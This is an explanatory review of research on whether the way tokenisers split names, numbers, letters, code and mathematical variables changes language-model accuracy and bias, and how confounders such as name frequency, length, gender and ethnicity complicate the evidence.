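*Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free* (Tomar, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025) adapted all 1,319 questions for India, China, Japan, Korea and Africa as a whole. It also changed foods, currencies and activities, and tested six open models with five prompt styles. Llama-3.1-8B did worst again, losing an average of 13 points on the African version and 8.7 on the Japanese one. Gemma 3 27B gained 1.3 points on the Chinese version. Three computer science graduates of Indian origin checked all the adaptations, so they could have missed awkward Korean or Nigerian details.

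One example from Tomar and colleagues changes only the name in a maths problem. Jim watches television for 2 hours and then reads for half as long, three times a week, and the question asks for his total over four weeks. Mixtral-8x7B correctly answered 36 for Jim. It answered 8 for Rohan and Musa, and 12 for Li, Sujin and Ken, mostly because it left out the three times a week. "Li" and "Ken" are so short and common that the tokeniser probably keeps them whole, so splitting is unlikely to explain those two failures. If the model had memorised the original problem, that would explain all five. But they chose this example because the model failed, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

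### Local names in nine languages

Xu and colleagues isolated names better in their multilingual test, which changed names but kept foods, currencies and family terms the same. Many of the original translations had only respelled the English names. The researchers asked native speakers for local replacements, so Carla in a Swahili question could become Zainabu.

The table shows how many of the 17 models with a names-only score did better or worse with the new names. A few scores did not change.

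| Language | Models that improved | Models that got worse | Median change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 13 | 2 | +1.3 |
| Chinese | 14 | 2 | +1.3 |
| Igbo | 12 | 5 | +0.9 |
| Yoruba | 10 | 7 | +0.2 |
| Twi | 9 | 8 | +0.1 |
| Swahili | 7 | 9 | −0.2 |
| English | 3 | 14 | −1.6 |
| French | 1 | 16 | −1.7 |
| Japanese | 1 | 16 | −2.3 |

The results are almost the reverse of what we would expect if splitting names into more tokens lowered accuracy. Names from five African languages, which are rare in training data, did little harm to accuracy and often seemed to improve it. Most models did worse with French and Japanese names, which are far more common. A local name may suit the rest of an Amharic sentence better than a respelled English one, which could offset any harm from its rarity.

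The differences between languages are weak evidence, because a few awkward templates could have moved most of the scores together, as in the English results. Xu and colleagues also did not report how many tokens the old and new names took. Still, the results cover models as recent as Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen 3.5, and do not suggest that unfamiliar names generally lower accuracy.

### Relating token counts to errors

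A more direct test is whether accuracy falls as the number of tokens rises. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this for whole languages, using multiple-choice questions on five subjects in 16 African languages. For each of ten models and each subject, it fitted a line relating accuracy to the average number of tokens per word. All 50 lines sloped downwards, and 12 were still significant after a correction for the number of tests. In elementary maths, the line was still significant for only three models. For one of them, Qwen2.5-32B, each extra token per word was associated with accuracy 11 points lower.

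Like Ghosh and Jyothi, Lundin and colleagues did not separate the effect of tokenisation from that of scarce training data.

Comparing individual items can remove some of these influences. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) did this for 2,007 words in spelling puzzles. Longer words were harder, but they also tend to have more tokens, so the study used partial correlation, which measures how closely two things vary together after allowing for a third. Within the Qwen family, whose five models shared a tokeniser, token count no longer predicted success once the analysis allowed for the number of letters. Spelling puzzles are very different from word problems, so the result doesn't carry over to names, but the method would. Karim and colleagues could have tested whether the questions that gained the most tokens were also the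 ones whose answers changed from right to wrong, but they reported token counts for only one question.

Errors in the text or the marking can also look like an effect of language. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 97.6% on English grade-school problems and 80.0% on the French versions. Much of the gap came from the marking program, which misread French number formats such as 2.000 for two thousand. Some translations were also wrong. After the researchers fixed both problems, the scores were 99.6% in English and 98.4% in French.

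On the corrected test, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored at least 98% in all eleven languages, including Bengali, Telugu and Thai, which many tokenisers cut into small pieces. These scores are somewhat inflated, because when most strong models failed a question, the researchers retranslated or reworded it until a model could solve it. Even so, models from late 2025 could solve nearly all of these problems in languages where names and most other words are likely to take several tokens.

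## Can token count be separated from everything else a name carries?

None of the name swaps described so far changed only the number of tokens. A property that varies with tokenisation and could cause the same result, such as a name's rarity, is a *confounder*. To find out whether token count itself matters, a researcher has to hold the confounders constant or remove their influence another way.

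### Six confounders

Of the other things a name carries, its frequency in the training text is the most important. An and Rudinger counted how often 608 first names appear in Wikipedia and a large collection of books, both part of the training text of BERT and RoBERTa. Single-token names were more frequent on average than names split into several tokens.

Name length also varies with token count. In An and Rudinger's data, Asian first names averaged 4.40 letters, compared with 6.48 for Black and 6.41 for Hispanic names, which may be why the tokeniser of GPT-2 and RoBERTa keeps a fairly large share of the Asian names whole. Length has its own effect in some tasks. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, the study of spelling puzzles, covered 39 model configurations and reported a partial correlation with success of −0.446 for the number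 of letters and only −0.110 for the number of tokens.

A name also suggests a gender and an ethnicity. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models choose between two first names to fill a gap in a sentence. Across 300,000 responses, the models tended to prefer names that were older, more popular, more associated with white people and less stereotypically male. Gender had the largest effect, followed by age, popularity and race. This task had no correct answer, but similar differences occur in tasks that do. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models questions such as whether Savir might be at the party, given that Savir is probably going to be there. The models' answers varied with the gender and origin of the names.

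Some names belong to famous people or characters. *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024) replaced celebrities' names in logic puzzles with ordinary ones, on the theory that what a model has learned about a celebrity could interfere with its reasoning. Knowledge about a character can also help. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), which tests whether models detect insincere politeness, renamed the characters in 508 multiple-choice questions and left the plot and dialogue unchanged. Four of the five models lost between 3.5 and 9.7 points on average. If the models had learned about the characters in training, the new names removed the link to that knowledge, but they also changed the tokens, so either change could have caused the drop.

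A name can also be an ordinary English word, such as "Will" or "Grace", and a tokeniser can split other names so that one piece is a word. *What's in a Name?* (2020) found that BERT's tokeniser cut "Tobey" into [To][bey] and "Injuin" into [In][juin]. A model trained to correct grammar deleted "Injuin" from a sentence, probably because it processed the first piece as a misplaced "in". Other names closely resemble a word. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) collected real names that are one letter away from the name of a place, organisation, mineral or bacterium.

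Finally, the model may have memorised the original question. A well-known puzzle describes a politically active woman called Linda and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. "Bank teller" must be at least as likely, since it includes bank tellers who are feminists. *A Peek into Token Bias* changed "Linda" to "Bob" because the puzzle is so widely published that a model could answer it correctly from memory. Both names are short and common, so if a model fails with Bob, the number of tokens is probably not the reason. Models may also have memorised the original GSM8K questions.

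### Why frequency is the hardest to remove

A name's frequency affects accuracy in two ways. It largely determines whether the name gets its own token, based on the tokeniser's training text, and how many examples of the name the model sees in its own training text. Models would therefore tend to be more accurate on single-token names even if splitting a name did no harm.

Suppose that a model answers 90% of questions correctly when they contain common names and 84% when they contain rare ones, however the tokeniser cuts them. Of 100 common names, 80 are whole, and of 100 rare names, 10 are whole:

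| | Common names | Rare names | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 80 | 10 | 89.3 |
| Split | 20 | 90 | 85.1 |

Questions with split names score 4.2 points lower in this example, even though splitting has no effect. Comparing whole and split names separately among common names and among rare ones would show no difference.

Other confounders include fame, which makes a name more frequent and also gives it associations. If a name is also an ordinary word, its uses as a word make it more likely to be a single token without teaching the model anything about the name. Gender and ethnicity are linked to frequency and can also influence an answer directly, through stereotypes.

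A model may also learn a name less well because the tokeniser splits it, since a split name shares its vectors with other words. This is part of the effect of tokenisation, so an analysis that corrected for how well the model knows each name would remove part of the effect it was meant to measure. Retokenisation doesn't capture this part either, because it changes the split only after training.

Comparisons of natural text are subject to the frequency problem. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) found that models generally do better on inputs in which the tokeniser splits no words. One of its examples is a sentence about ostriches, in which the tokeniser splits "Ostriches" into [O][str][ich][es]. But texts about ostriches also differ from other texts in ways unrelated to tokenisation.

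Two studies of ordinary words tried to correct for frequency and still found some effect of splitting. *Different Tokenization Schemes Lead to Comparable Performance in Spanish Number Agreement* (2024) tested whether a model predicts the right article for singular and plural nouns. Single-token plurals were more frequent than split ones, and the model did better on frequent nouns, but how the tokeniser split a noun still had an effect after the analysis allowed for frequency. The model nevertheless did well with every kind of split. *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content* (2024) measured how well models' word vectors reflect similarity of meaning. In a set of words balanced for frequency, splitting made the vectors worse for words with a single meaning and for verbs with several, though not for every type of word.

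These results make an effect on names plausible. But the model in the Spanish test only had to choose an article, and the word-vector results did not involve answering questions.

### Which names get their own token

*Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) is the largest survey of names and tokenisers. Its method, NameTrace, runs 497,583 single-word first names, taken from Florida's voter register and state baby-name records, through the tokenisers of 12 models. At least one tokeniser kept 23,095 of the names (4.6%) whole, and all 12 kept 4,052 (0.8%) whole.

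Most of those half a million names are very rare, so the share of *people* whose name is a single token is far higher. The counts are also generous. A name qualified if any one of eight versions of it was a single token, including versions in lower case and without a leading space. In the middle of a sentence, what matters is the version with a space and a capital letter:

| Tokeniser | Names whole with a space and a capital | Names whole in any version |
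|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 14,528 | 20,020 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10,108 | 16,371 |
| GPT-5 | 6,769 | 13,575 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,148 | 9,131 |
| Qwen3 32B | 5,059 | 8,716 |
| GPT-4 | 5,051 | 8,685 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 4,998 |

The zero for DeepSeek would mean that not even " John" is a single token in mid-sentence, which is hard to believe. An error in the check seems more likely. If so, DeepSeek's other count and the number of names that all 12 tokenisers keep whole are probably too low as well. The 12 tokenisers also split the names in only eight distinct patterns, because GPT-4, OLMo 3 and Phi-4 share one pattern, and GPT-5 and two open models from OpenAI share another.

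Nayeem and Rafiei then examined 7,469 fairly common names whose bearers mostly belong to one gender and one racial or ethnic group. They found that 49.8% of the men's names and 25.7% of the women's stayed whole in at least one tokeniser. The share was 47.2% for white names, 46.4% for Asian and Pacific Islander names and 17.6% for Black names. When they grouped names by both gender and race or ethnicity, it ranged from 64.8% for white men's names to 12.1% for Black women's.

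To see how much of this is due to frequency and length, they fitted a regression with all the properties at once. It produces odds ratios for the chance that at least one tokeniser keeps the name whole:

| Property | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency, one standard deviation higher | 2.94 | 2.74 to 3.15 |
| Length, one standard deviation longer | 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.55 |
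| Men's names compared with women's | 3.36 | 2.98 to 3.78 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander names compared with white | 1.55 | 1.26 to 1.91 |
| Hispanic names compared with white | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.55 |
| Black names compared with white | 0.42 | 0.36 to 0.50 |

For a name with a 40% chance of being a single token, an increase of one standard deviation in frequency raises that chance to 66%, while an increase of one standard deviation in length lowers it to about 25%.

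The odds ratio for gender is larger than the one for frequency, even though tokeniser training only counts strings and doesn't record anyone's gender. A gender gap can arise only from how the names are spelled or how often they occur in text. The regression measured how common names are among Florida's voters, which can differ from how common they are in text. Much text concerns men who were prominent in politics, sport or history, so men's names probably occur more often in print than their share of the electorate would suggest. If so, some of the gender effect is due to frequency in text.

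Matching names on an imperfect measure of frequency, such as the number of voters with each name, tends to leave the single-token names more frequent in text. If two names have the same number of voters but only one is a single token, that name is probably more frequent in text, since names get their own token by being frequent.

### Patterns of error in 686 names

An and Rudinger's *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) was an early attempt to separate token count from race and gender. They sorted names into 24 subgroups by race or ethnicity (four categories), gender (two) and number of tokens in BERT's tokeniser (one, two or three). They took up to 30 names from each subgroup, 686 in total.

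An and Rudinger put these names into multiple-choice questions from Social IQa, a set of questions about everyday social situations. In one, Kai made a wish and believed it would come true, and the question is how you would describe Kai. The correct answer should not depend on the name. From 50 such questions, they generated about 4.8 million versions with different names and wrong answers, then recorded which wrong answers misled a version of BERT trained for the task.

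They summarised the results for each name in a *success-rate vector*, which has one entry for each of 736 words. Each entry is the percentage of times the model chose a wrong answer containing that word when it was offered one. "Success" here means misleading the model. When the question was about Nichelle, for instance, the model chose wrong answers containing "violent" 183 times out of 5,457, or a little over 3%.

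An and Rudinger then tested whether the vectors of two subgroups formed separate clusters. They averaged three randomly chosen vectors from each subgroup to get its central point, then assigned every name to the nearer of the two points. If the subgroups did not differ, the assignments would be right about half the time. They tested significance by shuffling the names between the subgroups 10,000 times and repeating the procedure.

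For nearly all pairs of subgroups, the assignment was right almost every time. This was true of subgroups of the same race and gender that differed only in their number of tokens, such as Black women's names with one token and with three, and of subgroups with the same number of tokens but a different race. An exception was single-token Asian names, for which the vectors of men's and women's names were indistinguishable. The results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 were similar but weaker.

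The separation by race shows that token count can't explain all the differences between names. The separation by token count is harder to interpret, because An and Rudinger did not match the subgroups for frequency or length. Black women's names with one token are probably more common and shorter than those with three, so either difference could have produced the clusters. An and Rudinger also noticed some weak clustering by frequency.

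Their measure also describes the pattern of errors, not how many there are. Suppose that answers with "violent" mislead the model 4% of the time for one name and 2% for another, while answers with "quiet" mislead it 2% of the time for the first name and 4% for the second. The two names' vectors are easy to tell apart, but the model is equally accurate with both.

An and Rudinger also tried to remove the differences by retraining. They copied the training questions with new names, spread evenly over the groups and token counts, which made the training set 16 times larger. The subgroups were still easy to separate. They concluded that the differences come mainly from the model's original training and that balancing the names later doesn't undo them. We can't tell from this result whether frequency or tokenisation is responsible, because the original training had already fixed both.

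### Matched pairs in NameTrace

Nayeem and Rafiei went further by matching individual names in 200 pairs. In each pair, one name was a single token in the Qwen, Llama and Ministral tokenisers, while the other was split into two or three tokens in all three. They illustrate the difference with "Emily" and "Emilee".

Both names in a pair came from the same one of eight groups, defined by gender and by race or ethnicity. Within each group, Nayeem and Rafiei gave every possible pair a score and kept the 25 best pairs that shared no names. A lower score is a closer match:

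$$|\Delta \log n| + \tfrac{1}{4}\left(|\Delta \ell| + [\text{first letters differ}]\right) + \tfrac{3}{2}\left(|\Delta r| + |\Delta g|\right)$$

Here n is the number of voters with the name, ℓ is its number of letters, and Δ is the difference between the two names. The race share r is the proportion of the name's bearers who have the group's race or ethnicity, and the gender share g is the proportion who have the group's gender. The square bracket is 1 if the first letters differ and 0 otherwise. Suppose one name has 400 voters, six letters and a race share of 0.80, and the other has 500 voters, seven letters and a race share of 0.84. If everything else is the same, the score with natural logarithms is 0.22 + 0.25 + 0.06, or 0.53.

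The test did not ask the models to solve anything. Each prompt described a task, such as reviewing applicants for a fellowship, gave a name and a short summary of the person's record, and ended with "In one adjective", the name, and "seems". Nayeem and Rafiei then read the probabilities of a fixed list of adjectives from a layer in the middle of the model. Each adjective had a weight, such as +5.00 for "excellent", +0.94 for "promising" and −3.13 for "lacking". The score for a name is the average weight, with each adjective counted according to its probability:

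$$S(\text{name}) = \sum_a P(a \mid \text{name})\, w_a$$

The gap for a pair is the score of the single-token name minus the score of the split name. For the medical task, the weights favour words such as "worried" and "ill", so a higher score means more concern about the patient. Half of the pairs served to choose the adjectives and the layer, and the results come from the other half:

| Task | Average gap, middle layer | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-3B | Average gap, output |
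|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship (promise) | 0.131 | 0.366 | 0.026 | 0.001 | −0.027 |
| Hiring (competence) | 0.072 | 0.200 | 0.013 | 0.004 | −0.100 |
| Medical (concern) | 0.059 | 0.170 | 0.004 | 0.004 | −0.213 |
| Lending (trustworthiness) | 0.051 | 0.154 | 0.002 | −0.003 | 0.081 |

All four average gaps in the middle layer are positive, and their confidence intervals exclude zero. They are also positive in each of the eight groups of names. But they are small, and moving just 1.6 percentage points of probability from "lacking" to "excellent" would produce the fellowship gap of 0.131.

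Most of the effect also comes from one model, Qwen3-4B, which accounts for more than nine tenths of every average in the second column. Llama's gaps are at least ten times smaller, and Ministral's are close to zero.

The last column matters most to anyone interested in what a model writes, because it shows what Nayeem and Rafiei found when they applied the same score at the output, where the model chooses its next word. The gaps for hiring and medical concern had reversed there, the fellowship gap was no longer distinguishable from zero, and only the lending gap kept its direction. Later layers can therefore cancel any advantage single-token names have in the middle of the network, or turn it into a disadvantage.

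A wider test with eight models was similarly mixed. In the middle layers, 23 of the 32 average gaps were positive, and 20 were significantly so. At the output, 22 of the 32 were negative. The choice of layer and adjectives also made a difference. Qwen3-4B had a lending gap of 0.154 in the main test and −0.070 in this one, which used a later layer and a different list of adjectives. The pattern also changed with further training. In Qwen3-4B, the gap for medical concern was 1.539 before instruction tuning and similar training and −0.056 afterwards, although the tokeniser was the same. (The researchers chose the layer separately for the two versions.)

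Two further experiments do not settle whether token count causes the gap. In one, Nayeem and Rafiei subtracted the average gap in the first half of the pairs from the gaps in the second half, which removed between 73% and 97% of the average gap. So the gap is not limited to a few names. But the subtraction would work equally well if the gap arose because single-token names are more frequent in text than their matched partners, since that difference would be present in both halves.

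In the other experiment, the researchers altered the hidden states at the two names, pushing one towards words like "competent" and the other away from them. When the model then had to choose between the two people, its choice shifted in the expected direction for all 200 pairs in Qwen and Llama and for 195 in Ministral. This shows that a model uses such information when it makes a choice. It doesn't show that token count put the information there, since the researchers derived the push from adjectives and added it themselves.

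Nayeem and Rafiei rightly describe single-token status as a predictor among names that are similar in the ways they could measure, and do not claim that tokenisation causes the gaps. They point out that nobody outside the developers can observe how often each name occurred in a model's training text.

### Strings just inside and just outside the vocabulary

*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) deals with frequency without matching. It uses a *regression-discontinuity design*, a method that economists often use when a rule with a sharp cut-off decides who receives something. Suppose everyone who scores at least 50 in an exam gets a scholarship. Students who score 49 and 50 are almost equally able, so a sudden jump in later results at the cut-off is probably due to the scholarship.

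A vocabulary has such a cut-off, because byte-pair encoding stops after a set number of merges. In the imaginary vocabulary of the first section, the last merge joined a pair with 500 occurrences. A name with 505 occurrences might therefore be a single token, while one with 495 is split into several. The model has seen both names about equally often, so frequency can hardly explain a sharp difference between them.

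Lesci and colleagues let the tokeniser's training run on past the cut-off to find out which strings it would have added next. They then trained a model with the normal vocabulary and measured the average log-probability it gave to each string when that string came next in a text. The analysis fits the equation

$$Y(v) = f(k_v) + \psi\, W_v$$

- Y(v) is the average log-probability of the string v.
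- k<sub>v</sub> is the string's rank, meaning the step at which the tokeniser would add it.
- f is a smooth trend, here a straight line, that captures how log-probability changes with rank. It absorbs the influence of frequency and of anything else that changes gradually.
- W<sub>v</sub> is 1 if the string is in the vocabulary and 0 if it isn't.
- ψ is the size of the jump at the cut-off, which is the effect of having a token.

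In a small model with 57 million parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000, the average log-probability at the cut-off was −7.72 for strings with their own token and −10.60 for strings without one. This difference of 2.88 means that having a token made a string more than 17 times as probable. With WordPiece, the difference was 2.51. In a model with 850 million parameters, it was about 1, or a factor of 2.7.

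The result was stable as long as the analysis included at least 1,000 strings on each side of the cut-off. The jump grew over most of the training, although one might expect it to shrink as the model improved, because a perfect model would give a string the same probability however the tokeniser cut it. The jump was smaller in the 340-million-parameter model than in the smallest one, but hardly any smaller at 850 million.

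This study provides the strongest evidence here that tokenisation has an effect of its own. Unlike a retokenisation experiment, it compares strings that the model saw in the same form in training and in the test. It also includes the effect of tokenisation on learning.

The setting Lesci and colleagues studied still differs considerably from a maths problem with a split name. The strings near the cut-off are words and word fragments of all kinds, few of them names. The method estimates the effect for these borderline strings, which may differ from the effect for a name that is far too rare to get a token. The models are also tiny by current standards. Lesci and colleagues had to train their own because developers rarely publish enough about a tokeniser to reconstruct which strings just missed the cut-off.

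Lesci and colleagues also measured probability rather than accuracy, and a string can become less probable without the model understanding it any less well. In a word problem, the name is already in the question, so the model only has to recognise it and perhaps copy it, which is much easier than predicting a name it has not yet seen. A lower probability could still cause mistakes when the model writes out its working, but the study did not test this.

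### Token count alone and reasoning accuracy

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared model accuracy on reasoning questions between names that differ in token count but match in frequency, length and social association. The closest studies either matched the names but measured something other than accuracy, or measured accuracy without matching the names.

*What's in a Name?* belongs to the second kind. It put up to 50 names into each of 328 sentences and had a BERT model correct the grammar. The model scored 50.9 out of 100 with the original names, 36.5 with the worst replacement for each sentence and 58.3 with the best. Picking the worst and best of 50 exaggerates the effect, but a quarter of the sentences got a different correction with at least one of the names.

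Token count did not explain this, as there was no significant difference between names of one, two, and three or more tokens. Specific pieces, such as the [In] of "Injuin", seemed to cause more trouble than the number of pieces. The confounders would normally make split names look worse, so finding no difference is mildly reassuring. However, this was a 2020 test of an early model that only corrected grammar.

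*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) tested token count in a different setting. Models that learn facts about invented people tend to answer multiple-choice questions better when the training sentences put the name before the description. Names are usually much shorter than descriptions, so token count might have explained the difference. To test this, the researchers invented names as long as the descriptions, such as "Archibald Wolfgang Montgomery Beauregard Fitzwilliam the Third". The models still did significantly better when the name came first, so length was not the main cause. The experiment compared two sentence orders, so it leaves open whether the models would have done better with shorter names.

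Token count alone could plausibly affect reasoning accuracy, given what Lesci and colleagues found about probabilities, but nobody has shown that it does or ruled it out. Researchers could test this directly by putting Nayeem and Rafiei's 200 pairs into the templates of GSM-Symbolic, which would take little extra work.

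## Which other small edits change the tokens?

Programmers reformat code, mathematicians rename variables, patients use brand names for their medicines, and everybody makes typing errors. All these edits change a model's tokens, and some lower accuracy far more than a name swap does. But they are not direct evidence about names, because each one also changes something else:

| Edit | Example of the change in tokens | What else changes |
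|---|---|---|
| Grouping digits differently | [578] or [5][7][8] | How much the model must work out in one step |
| Separating letters | Runs such as [abaa], or one letter at a time | The text gains separators and becomes longer |
| Adding a space in code | [.factor][ial] becomes [.][ factorial] | The layout becomes less usual |
| Capitalising a name in code | [ triangle][_area] becomes [ TRI][ANGLE][_AREA] | Capitals suggest a constant |
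| Renaming a mathematical variable | "r" becomes "qzxwvtnp", which takes several tokens | Any hint of what the variable stands for |
| Making a typing error | With the toy merges, [N][ancy] becomes [N][a][c][n][y] | Information about the intended word |
| Swapping drug names | "ibuprofen" becomes "Advil" (the split depends on the tokeniser) | The knowledge that the question tests |

The table orders the edits roughly by how much of the accuracy loss tokenisation explains, from most to least. Most of the tests below used models from 2025 or earlier. Researchers appear to have repeated only one of them, on renamed variables, with a model released in 2026.

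### Digits

Tokenisers split numbers differently. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 encode a three-digit number as one token, while Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2 encode each digit separately. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, point out that this changes the task as well as the input. To complete 347 + 231 = 578, Llama 3 must choose the whole answer in one step from about a thousand numbers, while Qwen 2 chooses three digits in turn, each from ten options. A random guess has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of being right either way, but the feedback during training differs. If a model answers 579, only the last digit counts as an error when each digit is a token, whereas the whole answer does when the number is a single token.

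To test this, they trained small four-layer models on three-digit addition and varied the tokens of the question and the answer separately. They wrote all numbers backwards, units first, so that a model could carry digits as it went along. The table shows the average accuracy of the five best versions of each model:

| Tokens in the question | Tokens in the answer | Correct sums (%) |
|---|---|---|
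| Single digits | Single digits | 100.0 |
| Single digits | Whole numbers | 98.9 |
| Whole numbers | Single digits | 98.6 |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85.3 |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the answer's tokens cause the difference and the question's tokens hardly matter. Their training curves support this, because models with the same kind of answer learned at a similar speed. Their probes support it too. Just before the answer, the probes could read all three digits in the models that answered with unsplit numbers, but only the units digit in the others. The accuracies in the table fit less well, since models reached about 99% when either the question or the answer was split. But the table covers only the best versions, so it leaves out the training runs that went badly.

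Either way, tokenisation caused the differences, because the sums and the models' design stayed the same. This agrees with the earlier experiment in which regrouping ten-digit numbers nearly doubled Llama's accuracy.

Adding a comma to a number can change how its digits are grouped into tokens without changing its value. Llama 3's tokeniser splits 1578 into [157][8], but 1,578 into [1][,][578]. In Baeumel and colleagues' survey of 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning, only about 10% reported how the tested models tokenise numbers, and 69% compared models with different schemes without mentioning the difference.

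### Letters inside a token

Counting the letters in a word is a well-known weakness of language models, and tokenisation is the usual explanation. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs*, tested it with random strings of two letters, such as "a" and "b". They wrote each string in four ways and had GPT-4o-mini count one of the letters. These are the results for counting "a" in strings of 20 to 30 letters, with 1,000 strings for each format:

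| Format | Correct without working (%) | Correct with working (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Letters run together | 15.1 | 9.1 |
| Spaces between letters | 16.1 | 24.9 |
| Commas and spaces between letters | 19.4 | 38.6 |
| Each letter in quotation marks | 15.8 | 81.6 |

Changing the format made a difference of more than 70 points when the model wrote out its working, but little difference when it didn't. This is probably because writing out the working lets the model go through the letters one at a time, which is easier if each letter has its own token.

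Uzan and Pinter (2026) object in *CharBench* that inserting separators, besides moving the token boundaries, adds noise, lengthens the input and produces text unlike the model's training data. They left the words unchanged and looked for properties that predicted errors, using 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters and seven models from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-V3.

When the models counted a letter, their success hardly correlated with the number of tokens in the word (−0.05 on average, where −1 would be a perfect negative relationship). It correlated more strongly with the number of times the letter occurred (−0.31) and the length of the word (−0.21). When the task was to find the position of a letter's first occurrence, accuracy fell as the token containing it grew longer (−0.23), but the number of tokens still made no difference.

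The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a model can learn the spelling of a short, common word from text but has to work out the letters of a random 30-letter string from the tokens themselves. Tokenisation is therefore a good explanation for failures on long random strings, but a weaker one for miscounting the letters in an ordinary word.

Newer models can partly recover the letters that their tokens hide if they have enough room to spell the tokens out in their reasoning. Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *SubTokenTest*, asked models to work out a final text from a log of keystrokes that included backspaces. GPT-4 got none right and GPT-5 got them all, but GPT-5 used about 1,000 tokens per answer on the keystroke tasks, compared with 22 for GPT-4.

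### Spaces and capitals in program code

In Java and Python, adding a space next to most operators doesn't change what a program does, so code is a good place to look for effects of tokenisation. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) applied 24 rewriting rules to programs, 18 that added spaces and 6 that changed the style of variable and function names. Nine open models then fixed bugs, summarised programs or translated them between the two languages, and automatic tests checked the results.

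One example is a call to a function named "factorial". The tokeniser splits ".factorial" into [.factor][ial], but adding a space after the dot makes "factorial" a single token. Adding the space also changed the model's translation of the program from wrong to correct.

Average accuracy over the nine models changed little, ranging from a gain of 0.3 points to a loss of 2.9 depending on the rule. The largest loss came from adding a space after every operator in Java, which lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 43.2% to 34.9%. The same rule lowered the accuracy of the strongest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, by only 0.1 points.

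As with name swaps, many more answers flipped between right and wrong than these averages suggest. Among the programs that a rule changed, the spacing rules flipped an average of 8.3% of answers and the naming rules flipped 9.3%. The models used greedy decoding, so the flips came from the edits.

Li and colleagues also checked whether a rule changed how the tokeniser split the names within a program. In Llama 3's tokeniser, for example, " sortedLst" is [ sorted][L][st], while " sorted_lst" is [ sorted][_lst]. More answers flipped when at least one name broke into different pieces:

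| Model | Naming rules, same pieces (%) | Naming rules, different pieces (%) | Spacing rules, same pieces (%) | Spacing rules, different pieces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 8.1 | 11.2 | 7.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 6.6 | 10.6 | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 6.6 | 10.8 | 5.8 | 7.1 |

We would expect this pattern if splitting names differently did some harm, and the names in a program are labels, much like people's names. But the comparison does not control for program length. Longer programs contain more names, so they are more likely to have one that splits differently, and they are probably harder too.

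Accuracy may also fall because the new spacing is less familiar to the model. In Java code on GitHub, an empty pair of brackets is about 700 times as common without a space inside as with one, and adding that space lowered Java accuracy by an average of 1.1 points. But rarity doesn't explain everything, since a space between a closing bracket and a dot is even rarer and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

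Capitals break words into more pieces, but programmers also conventionally use them to mark constants. Putting Python variable names in capitals lowered average accuracy by 0.9 points, while changing variable names like "input_clipboard" to "inputClipboard" raised it by 0.3. In Java, capitals lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Uzan and Pinter likewise found that mixed capitals had a measurable but modest effect on letter tasks and sometimes improved the results.

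Changing the spacing leaves the program's behaviour the same, so the spacing results are good evidence that models are sensitive to tokens or unusual layout. The naming results are weaker evidence because the style of a name can carry information.

### Renamed variables in advanced mathematics

A mathematical variable is also a label, and a problem about a cone has the same solution whether its radius is called "r" or "monument". Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, renamed the variables in 1,051 problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult contest for North American university students. They used four kinds of name and tested 18 models. In a later version of the study, they added a small test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, on a sample of 100 problems:

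| Kind of name | New name for the radius "r" | Average change, 18 models (points) | Change, DeepSeek-V4-Pro (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | radius | −0.8 | −3.5 |
| Unrelated | monument | −2.7 | −4.7 |
| Misleading | perimeterlength | −2.9 | −8.0 |
| Random letters | qzxwvtnp | −3.2 | −11.8 |

Token count alone explains these results poorly, and a name's meaning seems to matter at least as much. Helpful names such as "populationDensity" can also take several tokens, yet they did the least harm. Random letters probably take more tokens than misleading words, but the average losses were almost the same.

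When misleading names caused Claude Opus 4 to fail problems it had solved before, 63% of its solutions were very short or broke off early, compared with 1% when unrelated names caused the failure. Both kinds of name consist of ordinary words, so a difference in token count is unlikely to explain the gap.

Random-letter names could still lower accuracy because they split into several tokens. A long proof may repeat a variable dozens of times, and the model has to reproduce every token each time. That could explain the large loss for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the evidence is weak. The model solved a net 10 fewer problems out of 85, and the p-value of 0.021 would not be significant after correcting for testing four kinds of name.

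Hao and colleagues also tested one model on simpler algebra word problems. Its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 90.9% when the variables had unrelated names and to 89.3% when they were random letters. Both drops were significant. The researchers also describe a 2026 benchmark that makes 13 kinds of text change to problems from another competition, the AIME. The leading models were largely resilient to these changes.

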